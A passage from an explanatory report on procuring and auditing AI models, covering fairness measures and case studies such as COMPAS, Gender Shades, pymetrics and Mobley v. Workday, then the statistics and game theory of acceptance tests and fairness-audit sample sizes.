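Both papers responded to a public argument about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the vendor, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true. In the data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White ones reoffended. At those rates,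 a score with equal precision and equal true positive rates for both groups would have a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

The conflict is sometimes small enough to accept. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) reports that many models meet several of the measures at once if a buyer accepts small differences between groups, even when base rates differ moderately. For example, if the base rates are 25% and 20%, and both groups have precision and true positive rates of 80%, the formula gives false positive rates of 6.7% and 5%. A better model also reduces the conflict. With the original base rates of 50% and 20%, raising precision and the true positive rate to 95% would cut the false positive rates to 5% and 1.25%. The proofs concern yes/no outcomes, and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that the conflict need not carry over to a model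 that predicts an amount, such as the cost of a repair.

### Choosing a measure

The best argument for equal error rates is that people who don't deserve a bad decision should face the same risk of one, whatever their group. Equal precision matters more to whoever acts on the result. If a flag means an 80% chance of fraud for one group and 50% for another, investigators will learn to take the second group's flags less seriously. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly argue that a decision-maker who knows that equal scores mean different things for different groups has an incentive to treat the groups differently.

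Calibration alone is a weak requirement, however, because a model that gives everyone in a group the same score can meet it, as Agent C did in the confidence example. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) puts calibration first for risk scores and rejects equal error rates as a requirement, but also recommends that the score separate positive from negative cases equally well in each group. Calibration and equal separation are compatible, so a buyer of a risk score can ask for both.

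Equal selection rates are the crudest of the measures, since a seller can achieve them by choosing people carefully from one group and at random from the other. Their great advantage is that they can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. An employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done the job, so it can't calculate a true positive rate for its hiring tool. Past decisions may also be a poor substitute for the correct answers if the people who made them were biased. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require them, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

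*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing a fairness measure according to what the decision does. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that only triggers a closer look, equal false positive rates for detaining people, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads. This seems a sensible starting point. An investigation burdens an honest customer, so the insurer should probably look first at the false positive rate. It should choose the measure and the largest gap it will accept before it sees any results, because afterwards it could nearly always find some measure by which its preferred model looks fair. It should still ask for the four counts for each group, because it can work out every measure except calibration from them.

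### Gender Shades

Many fairness problems arise because the model performs worse for some people, not because of this conflict. Better data would help those people without harming anyone else.

Face analysis software was such a case. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three products that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. The sellers' documentation gave no accuracy figures on existing tests. Standard collections of face photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so the two researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled the skin type labels. The products' error rates in spring 2017 were:

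| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A buyer who compared only men with women, or only darker with lighter skin, would have missed the largest gap. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The choice of test photographs mattered as much. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government collection, were darker-skinned women. With that collection's mix of people, IBM's error rates for the four groups would have averaged about 5% instead of 12%.

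The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained part of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the South African portraits alone, which were consistent and covered a wide range of skin types. Every product still had its highest error rate on darker-skinned women.

The researchers sent the results to Microsoft, Face++ and IBM in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. All three released new versions within about six months. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, the gap in error rates between the best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. The three companies tested first could have fixed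 much of the problem earlier. They did not have the test photographs, but they knew from the paper what kind of pictures it used, so the improvement on other photographs may have been smaller.

IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that predicted gender.

### A health score with the wrong target

A model can also pass a fairness test because the test contains the same mistake as the model. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported an example in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), a study of a commercial score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. They had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital, which automatically considered patients for extra care if their score was in the top 3%.

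At that cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. The seller had trained the model to predict the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need. Spending on Black patients was about $1,800 a year lower per person than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The model predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a hospital that tested its calibration against costs would have found nothing wrong. Choosing patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those automatically considered from 17.7% to 46.5%.

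Obermeyer's team then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. Soon after the study came out, New York's health and insurance regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the score.

Buyers of other models can easily check for a similar problem by asking exactly what the seller trained the model to predict. Epic's first sepsis model had this kind of problem because it learned to predict when clinicians noticed sepsis rather than when patients developed it. A hiring tool trained on past promotions, or a fraud model trained on past investigations, may have it too.

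### An audit of hiring software

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants by having them play online games. The data covered 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each employer, pymetrics trained models on the game results of at least 50 current employees and recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The company could not edit or veto the research.

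The combined results pass the four-fifths rule. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest impact ratio was 0.90. But employers hire for one position at a time, and US guidelines also assess discrimination by position. Bommasani and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for each position with at least 30 applicants from the group being assessed.

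Of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, 10.6% showed adverse impact against them, after a correction for the number of tests. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figure was 5.3% of 883 positions. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most selected group in the positions with adverse impact, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

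In Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), researcher Sarah Bana explains that a model can look balanced on average while favouring a group for warehouse jobs and disfavouring it for finance jobs. The average would mislead an employer that hires only for finance.

The study covers only one vendor, and its findings about game results may not apply to résumés. The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so they could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. Under US law, adverse impact is enough to start an investigation but does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal.

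The study also found that the same people kept failing. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. An employer cannot detect this pattern by testing its own tool, because it depends on what the vendor's other customers do.

### Language models as recruiters

Many employers now use general language models to read résumés. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 14 of these models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, with a method that economists have long used on human recruiters. They wrote 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level job adverts. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. Each model answered yes or no to whether the applicant should get a phone interview.

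The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured the White names by 2.12 percentage points. In 953 pairs only the White name got a yes, and in 443 only the Black name did. Human employers in a large field experiment had favoured White names by 1.6 points. None of the models released in 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. In a similar test of men's and women's names, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The newest OpenAI model tested, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap in either test.

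Gao and colleagues think changes in how developers train models to behave well explain the reversal, though the experiment did not test this. They regard a bias in either direction as a failure. Whether gaps of this size would break the four-fifths rule depends on the share of applicants the employer interviews. A gap of 2 percentage points gives an impact ratio of 0.96 if the interview rates are 50% and 48%, and 0.75 if they are 8% and 6%.

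The average gap also understates how often a name changes the answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two applications got different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points, but they still matter to the applicants affected. A buyer should report both the gap and the share of pairs with different answers.

The wording of the job advert also matters. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download. When adverts used "agentic" language, which stresses drive and independence, the models scored women lower, and language that stressed cooperation partly reversed this. Wording that hinted at excluding people lowered the scores of non-White candidates by much more. The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's race or gender, so these results do not directly contradict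 those of Gao and colleagues, who gave the models only names. An employer can check whether its software passes such labels to the model and remove them.

A hiring agent that learns from its results could also become biased after the sale. In a game run by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago, language models assigned members of four invented ethnic groups to jobs and then learned whether each hire had worked out. The groups were equally able, but the models were more likely than human players to form biases about them, according to Yildirim's *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (2026).

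Paired applications are probably the best fairness test for a small buyer, because they need no information about real people's race or gender and work on any product that accepts applications. The buyer takes some of its own past applications, changes only the name, and counts how often the answer changes and in which direction. It should use its own adverts, settings and instructions, since the 14 models were tested with one short prompt and their reasoning switched off. The test can miss differences in how a model treats groups that arise through schools, postcodes or career breaks.

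### What gets in the way of a test

To compare groups, the buyer has to know who belongs to each. In the pymetrics data, 60% of applicants had given no race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact because many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. Some buyers guess race from names and addresses, but wrong guesses make a gap look smaller. If two groups are equally large and the guess is wrong at random for 20% of each, a real gap of 10 points will appear as 6. A voluntary survey of some applicants, which the employer stores separately from their applications, usually gives better data, although those who answer may differ from those who do not.

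People also belong to several groups at once. Suppose a lender approves 80% of young men, 40% of older men, 40% of young women and 80% of older women, and the four groups are equally large. It approves 60% of each sex and 60% of each age group, so separate checks on sex and age show no difference. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that checking a few groups can miss unfairness to others. Five racial groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combinations, and many will have too few cases for a reliable result, though the number needed depends on how small a gap the buyer wants to detect. A buyer can reasonably test in full the combinations it has most reason to worry about and check the rest only for large differences.

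Sellers can tune a model to pass the audit. A vendor who knows that the pass mark is 0.8 can adjust the cut-offs until its test data give 0.81. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics examined seven of its models and confirmed that the company had constrained them in training to avoid adverse impact, yet about one position in ten still showed adverse impact against Black applicants. Part of the reason may be that the people in the training data differed from those who later applied. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work in which Sariola and colleagues rebalanced hiring data until the usual measures showed the groups as equal, but still found a gap of about 10% when they used data from experiments with matched applicants.

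A seller's fairness certificate is weak evidence because it covers only the cases in the seller's test. This is true even if the certificate uses cryptography to prove the result without revealing the model. The buyer should repeat the test on its own applicants.

### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 has required employers to have an independent auditor test any automated tool they use to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. The audit must have taken place within the previous year. The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race, and by the two combined. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The law was the first of its kind in the country, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026).

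The law does not cover age or disability, and it sets no pass mark. An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it could be sued under other laws. A vendor may give an auditor data from many employers. Bommasani and colleagues criticise the city's worked example because it seems to merge all of these data, which would hide the kind of bias they found at pymetrics. An employer who wants a more informative audit can ask for the results by position.

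Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues reported searching 391 employers' websites and finding 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer that believes its tool does not substantially assist decisions need not publish anything.

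The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement in December 2025 and found that it relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

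This may not last. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts more aggressive enforcement by the department in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may settle how far the seller of a hiring tool is responsible for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said that he had applied unsuccessfully more than 100 times to companies that used its software, and that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Dunham reports that Judge Rita Lin has ruled that federal law can treat Workday as an employer because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do themselves. The ruling let the case go forward, but no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

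In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

Workday asked Judge Lin on 10 November 2026 to break up the age group and to refuse class actions on race, sex, age and disability, which it says could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. Two companies built the three features in dispute, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to set them. Applicants also reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a feature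 as from nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over did not include it. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Workday's defence is that recruiters and managers at each company that buys its software decide whom to reject. If it wins on that point, applicants will have more reason to sue those companies. Bana told Dunham that "the legal exposure sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". According to Mills, a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

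*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), however, reports that a federal memo of June 2026 argued that enforcement against this kind of unintended discrimination conflicts with the main employment discrimination law. The memo may lead to fewer government investigations, but Mobley and the others who joined him are private plaintiffs. Another private case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, will test whether a vendor that scores applicants owes them the disclosures that credit agencies must make.

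An employer can partly protect itself by recording which applicants the software scored, which features were on, what the settings were, and what a person decided afterwards, with group data stored separately. Neither side in the Workday case seems to have all of these records. With them, an employer can repeat the fairness test every year for each position and answer applicants who ask whether the software played any part in their rejection.

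## How an acceptance test works and how large it must be

In an acceptance test, the buyer runs the delivered model on cases with known answers and pays only if the model gets enough of them right. The cases are a sample of the buyer's work, so a good model will sometimes fail by chance and a bad one will sometimes pass. How often this happens depends on the number of cases and the pass mark.

### The chance that a model passes

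Li and colleagues define a model's quality as the share of its outputs that meet the buyer's criteria. If the test cases are a random sample, the number of right answers behaves like the number of heads from a biased coin. For a model of quality *a*, a test of *T* cases and a pass mark of *k* right answers:

chance of passing = sum, for *i* from *k* to *T*, of C(*T*, *i*) × *a*^*i* × (1 − *a*)^(*T* − *i*)

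C(*T*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of *T*. Suppose a seller advertises a fraud-detection model that is right 92% of the time but could deliver a cheaper one that is right 86% of the time.

| Test cases | Right answers needed | 92% model passes | 86% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% | 28% |
| 100 | 90 | 82% | 16% |
| 300 | 270 | 91% | 2% |
| 300 | 268 | 96% | 5% |

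With 100 cases, the buyer rejects nearly one honest delivery in five and accepts one bad delivery in six. Tripling the number of cases removes most errors of both kinds. The last two rows show that a small change in the pass mark reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so the buyer has to decide which is worse.

The pass mark should be lower than the advertised accuracy. If the buyer required 92 right answers out of 100, a model that is 92% accurate would fail 41% of the time. A buyer also cannot enforce a 90% minimum exactly, because a model that is exactly 90% accurate passes a 90% mark only a little more than half the time.

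Grading is often the main expense, and testing in stages can reduce it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies contracts in which the buyer sees a cheap, rough evaluation first and then decides whether to pay for a full one. A buyer can also grade the cases in stages. Suppose the buyer plans to grade 300 cases but rejects the model after the first 100 if 85 or fewer are right. This early check rejects 43% of models that are 86% accurate, at a third of the full grading cost, and only about 1% of models that are 92% accurate.

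The formula holds only if the seller has not seen the test cases. *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (2023) assumes that the buyer commits to its test set in advance and that the seller cannot see it until after delivering the model. Keeping the test set hidden is easy when the buyer receives the model's files. With a hosted model, running the test sends the questions, though not the answers, to the provider, so the buyer should have fresh cases ready for the next test.

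### When a seller has reason to cheat

Li and colleagues treat the sale as a game with three stages:

1. The seller publishes several models, each with a price and an announced quality.
2. The buyer orders one of them or none.
3. The seller chooses which model to deliver. Without knowing that choice, the buyer decides whether to test and what pass mark to use.

A buyer who tests the model and rejects it pays only for the test. The seller will deliver either the model the buyer ordered or the worst one on the list. Each extra point of accuracy takes more training data than the last, so a seller who cheats saves the most by delivering the worst model.

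Suppose, with invented figures, that the good model is worth $100,000 to the buyer and the bad one $20,000. The price is $80,000. The good model costs the seller $30,000 per sale and the bad one $10,000, so the seller earns $50,000 by being honest and $70,000 by cheating. The game can end in three ways.

**Testing costs too much.** A test can save the buyer at most $60,000, the difference between the price and the bad model's value. If the test costs more than that, the buyer never runs it and the seller always cheats.

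**Testing does not deter.** Cheating earns 1.4 times as much as honesty, so a test deters the seller only if the good model is more than 1.4 times as likely to pass. With ten cases and a pass mark of nine, the good model passes 81% of the time and the bad one 58%, which is just short of that. If no worthwhile pass mark deters the seller, it always cheats and the buyer does best to reject everything. (Here the buyer could demand ten out of ten, but it would then reject 57% of good models.)

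**Testing works, but neither side settles on one course.** If the buyer always tested, the seller would be honest and the test would be a waste of money. If the buyer never tested, the seller would cheat. In the stable outcome, the seller sometimes cheats and the buyer sometimes tests, each just often enough that the other gains nothing by changing:

chance of cheating = (*g* × buyer's gain from a good model + cost of the test) / (*b* × buyer's loss from a bad model + *g* × buyer's gain from a good model)

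chance of testing = seller's saving from cheating / (*b* × seller's profit from cheating − *g* × seller's honest profit)

Here *g* is the chance that a good model fails the test, and *b* is the chance that a bad model fails it. The buyer's gain is $20,000 and its loss is $60,000. In Li and colleagues' game the buyer picks the most profitable pass mark, but the table below keeps it at 90%.

| Test cases | Cost of the test | Seller cheats | Buyer tests | Buyer's average gain |
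|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5,000 | 16% | 40% | $7,400 |
| 300 | $5,000 | 11% | 31% | $11,100 |
| 300 | $1,000 | 4.5% | 31% | $16,400 |
| 300 | $20,000 | 36% | 31% | −$8,800 |

If the buyer could see the quality, it would gain $20,000 every time. In the last row it would do better not to order.

A cheaper test makes the seller cheat less, because if the seller cheated as often as before, the buyer would now always test. It does not make the buyer test more often, because the buyer's testing rate depends on how much the seller saves by cheating. A buyer who knows that a seller could save a lot should test more often, even with no other reason for suspicion.

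A low price can leave the buyer with a worse model by removing its reason to test. In an example that Li and colleagues call the trading trap, a bad model is worth 11 to the buyer and costs 9, while a good one is worth 1,000 and costs 10. The buyer does best to order the bad model, even though a test costs almost nothing. If it ordered the good model and received the bad one, it would still be ahead by 1, so it would have no reason to test, and the seller knows this. If the good model cost more than 11, the buyer would lose money on a bad delivery and so have a reason to test. Li and colleagues also find that, for this reason, some buyers switch to the good model when its price rises.

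Li and colleagues also simulated the game with five versions of an image classifier, trained on 10,000 to 50,000 pictures from the standard CIFAR-10 collection. The versions were 85.9% to 95.3% accurate. When testing was free, the buyer needed only a few hundred test pictures, such as 300, to gain almost as much as if it could see the model's quality directly. Larger tests let the buyer lower its pass mark. They also helped the seller, because buyers who expect to lose less from cheating will pay more.

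The simulated prices in the buyer's part of the study were only 10% above cost, which gives the seller a strong incentive to cheat. The second-cheapest model cost the seller 200 and sold for 220. Delivering the cheapest model instead, which cost 100, would raise the profit from 20 to 120. Even with a perfect test, the buyer would have to test 83% of the time to make the seller indifferent between cheating and delivering the right model.

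Some regulators worry that sellers treat customers differently once they see an order. Li and colleagues therefore examined a market in which the seller must decide what to deliver for each model on its list before seeing any order. They conclude that buyers then stop testing, the seller always delivers the worst model, and only that model sells, so neither side gains from the secrecy. It is doubtful that buyers would stop testing. A seller who decides in advance what to send to anyone ordering the good model faces the same choice as one who has seen the order, so occasional testing should deter both from sending a worse model. Either way, hiding orders does not seem to help, and buyers have more to gain by hiding their test cases.

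In the game, the seller knows exactly how good each model is, the buyer knows what the bad one would be worth, and the two never trade again. A real supplier that depends on repeat business has more to lose by cheating. The most important assumption is that a better model costs the seller more on every sale, which the paper explains as payments to the people whose data trained it. But copying most models costs almost nothing, so a seller who already has the good one saves nothing by sending the bad one. Sellers do have a reason to cheat with hosted models, where a better model usually costs more to run, and with models they have yet to build.

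### Paying for work the buyer cannot see

Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Delegated Classification*, study a seller who trains a model to order and can secretly save money on it, for instance by labelling only part of the data. If the buyer pays a flat fee, the seller earns most by doing as little as possible. If the buyer pays only when the model passes a test, the smallest payment that makes the better work worthwhile is:

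payment for passing = extra cost of the better work / (chance that the better model passes − chance that the cheaper one does)

Suppose the 92% model costs $20,000 more to build than the 86% one. With a 100-case test and a 90% pass mark, the buyer must offer about $29,900 for passing, on top of any fixed payment, to make the better model worth building. With 300 cases, that amount falls to about $22,500. The buyer pays it only when the model passes, so the extra 200 cases save about $4,100 on average. The larger test is worth it if each extra case costs less than about $20 to grade.

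When the seller has only two levels of effort, the best contract pays in full for any result that is more likely to come from more effort than from less, and pays nothing otherwise. In the 100-case test, that means 90 right answers or more. Saig and colleagues proved that this is the same rule statisticians use to design the most powerful test between two hypotheses. With more than two levels of effort, a simple pass mark is still best if a higher score always suggests more training data and additional data has diminishing returns. In experiments with recorded training results for many methods, the best contract was a pass mark more than 85% of the time. In the other cases, a simple contract usually cost less than 1% more than the best one.

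Setting the pass mark too high is worse than setting it too low. In their simulations, buyers who slightly overestimated what the seller could achieve received very poor models, because the seller gave up and used the smallest dataset. Underestimates reduced accuracy only gradually. For example, if the buyer in the 100-case test demanded 98 right answers, the 92% model would pass about 1% of the time. The seller could then expect only about $340 on average from a $29,900 payment, far less than the $20,000 cost of the extra work.

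The same problem recurs on every task when the buyer pays an agent. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, describe a provider that secretly chooses the language model and the number of tokens to spend. A provider that charges by the token gains by writing more than necessary or by using a cheaper model. They suggest paying the provider a share of the result's value instead. The provider uses the cheaper model below a certain share and the better one above it.

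In their model, each additional token improves the result less than the one before. If 4% is the smallest share at which a provider will do any work with a given model, the buyer's best offer is the square root of that, 20%. The provider then reaches 80% of the model's maximum quality. In tests with six pairs of freely available models, a simulated buyer and provider that learned by trial and error came close to these predictions. A buyer can use such a contract only if it can put a value on each result, which is easier for recovered debts than for legal advice.

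### Repeated runs, altered inputs and rare disasters

A buyer can test reliability and robustness with the same formula by changing what counts as a pass. For an agent, a task could pass only if the agent succeeds on all three attempts. For a fraud model, a claim could pass only if the model is right about the scan, the phone photograph and the retyped version. In the earlier example, two claims models were each right about 920 scans and 900 phone photographs, but one got 20 documents right only as scans, while the other got 70 right only as scans and 50 right only as photographs. If a document passes only when the model gets both versions right, the models score 900 and 850.

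The pass mark has to reflect the harder standard of repeated success. An agent that succeeds on each attempt 90% of the time, independently, will succeed three times in a row on only about 73% of tasks. To succeed three times in a row on 90% of tasks, it needs a success rate of about 96.5% on single attempts.

The number of cases in the formula is the number of different tasks, not the number of runs. Suppose an agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest. Running it five times on each of 100 tasks gives 500 results but no more information than running it once on each. A buyer that counted these as 500 cases would calculate a standard error (the typical size of a sampling error) of 2.2 percentage points, when the correct figure is 4.9.

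For rare and severe failures, such as an agent deleting a database, the buyer hopes to see none. A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't prove that it is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written for surgeons, explains a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of *n* patients had the event, we can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/*n*.

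The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* if the failure rate is *p*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a company whose agent handles 10,000 refunds a month might see 100 failures a month. One failure in the 300 tests would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6%.

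Very high reliability therefore takes many tests to demonstrate. Rabanser and colleagues say an unattended agent needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy in high-stakes work. Showing this would take 3,000 to 300,000 tests without a failure. Few buyers can run as many as 300,000 tests, so most have to limit what the agent can do instead, for example by blocking it from deleting anything.

### Gaps between groups

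The acceptance formula does not fit fairness, because fairness is measured as the difference between two groups' results, and that difference includes the sampling error of both. If the buyer compares true positive rates, only the positive cases count. For example, an audit of 10,000 claims might include 100 frauds by customers over seventy, and the true positive rate for that group would be estimated from those 100 claims.

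Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for the number of cases a buyer needs. For two equally large samples with true positive rates *a* and *b*, theirs simplifies to:

positive cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none (the significance level). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the stated size when it exists (the power). Distinguishing 90% from 85% takes 683 positive cases in each group. Distinguishing 90% from 80% takes 197, because the number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

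Finding 683 positive cases is hard if they are rare. Suppose 10% of cases are positive and the smaller group is 10% of the population, so that only one case in 100 is a positive case from that group. The number of cases the buyer must collect depends heavily on how it chooses them:

| How the buyer chooses cases | Total cases | Positive cases in the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| At random, until the smaller group has 683 positives | 68,300 | 683 |
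| At random, until the comparison has 80% power | 43,200 | 432 |
| The same number from each group | 13,700 | 683 |
| The same number from each group, positives only | 1,370 | 683 |

The second row is lower than the first because a random sample includes so many positives from the larger group that the estimate of that group's rate is almost exact, which means the smaller group needs fewer positives. Sampling by group cuts the work by about two thirds, and selecting known positives cuts the remaining work by nine tenths. Singh and colleagues also show that the ideal split gives more cases to the group whose results vary more, but here that would save only about ten cases.

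Selecting positives works well for a hospital that has confirmed its diagnoses. An insurer should be more careful, because its known frauds are only the ones its investigators caught. If they rarely looked at older customers, the known frauds in that group may be unusually obvious. The insurer also can't measure false positive rates from a sample of positives. To tell a false positive rate of 5% from one of 8%, it would need about 1,060 honest claims from each group, though these are much easier to find than known frauds.

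The number of cases needed also depends on the measure. Singh and colleagues calculated sample sizes for a model that predicted whether people in a US survey had high incomes. Detecting a 9-point gap between Black and White people in the rate of positive predictions took 855 cases, and detecting an 11-point gap in true positive rates took 1,379. Detecting a 0.3-point gap in the share of negative predictions that were right took 846,671. A buyer should therefore plan the test around the smallest gap that would change its decision, since testing for smaller ones can use up the whole budget.

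When a small test finds no gap, the buyer may have learned very little. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that a clean audit result looks the same whether there is no gap, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small. In their tests on artificial patient data, whether a gap was statistically significant depended more on its size relative to the smallest gap the sample could detect than on its size alone.

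*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If a lender rejects 80% of all applicants, it has a 5.5% chance of rejecting all 13 applicants from a group that it treats no differently, so even 13 rejections out of 13 would not be significant at the 5% level. The buyer has to collect more cases or review each decision about that group individually.

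Verdicts based on few cases are also fragile. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran fairness audits of the same models after changing only the numerical settings of the computation. Of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts where the margin of error included the pass mark, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. In one dataset, the comparison of true positive rates by race depended on 43 and 31 hospital readmissions, from only 38 and 24 patients. A buyer should ask for the margin of error with every fairness verdict and treat the verdict as undecided if that margin includes the pass mark.

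The usual test assumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise, so a small sample benefits the seller. A buyer can avoid this by reversing the burden of proof, as Singh and colleagues suggest internal audits might do. The contract could require evidence that the gap is below 5 points. If both groups' true rates were 90%, the test would need about 565 positive cases per group to give the model an 80% chance of passing. The model would usually fail a smaller test, so the seller would have a reason to help find more cases.

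### Testing many things at once

Each additional measure adds another chance of a false alarm. If a buyer checks 20 independent measures at the 5% level and the model has no real problem, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A contract that requires a model to pass ten independent tests, each of which a good model passes 95% of the time, will reject 40% of good models.

Repeated attempts make the opposite error more likely. A model that gets 86% of cases right has a 16% chance of passing the 100-case test with a 90% pass mark. If ten sellers each submit such a model, or one seller submits ten different ones, the chance that at least one passes is 82%. With 300 cases, that chance falls to 22%. A buyer who expects many submissions therefore needs a larger test than one who expects a single delivery, and should limit resubmissions.

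The simplest correction divides the 5% level by the number of measures. With 20 measures, each would have to meet a 0.25% level, and detecting the gap between 90% and 85% would take about 1,300 positive cases per group instead of 683. Roy and colleagues use the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the alarms raised. The tester ranks the results from least to most likely to be due to chance. With 20 measures, the limit is 0.25% for the first result, 0.5% for the second and so on up to 5%. The tester finds the last result in the ranking that meets its limit, and reports it and every result before it.

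The correction matters most when a buyer searches many combinations of sex, age and race. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) shows that checking a whole family of subgroups takes more cases as the family becomes more complex, meaning roughly that it can divide people up in more ways. The number of cases also grows with the inverse square of the error the tester will accept, so halving the error takes four times as many cases.

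The buyer can base acceptance on a few measures chosen before delivery, such as an accuracy figure, a safety requirement and one comparison between groups, and make the test large enough to assess them. Other measures can still point to a problem, but the buyer should confirm it on fresh cases before rejecting the model.

### What a seller does about untested qualities

A seller who knows which qualities the buyer will test has a reason to neglect the others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the standard analysis of this problem, considers workers whose jobs have several parts. One example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expect this to make teachers work harder on the basic skills in the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

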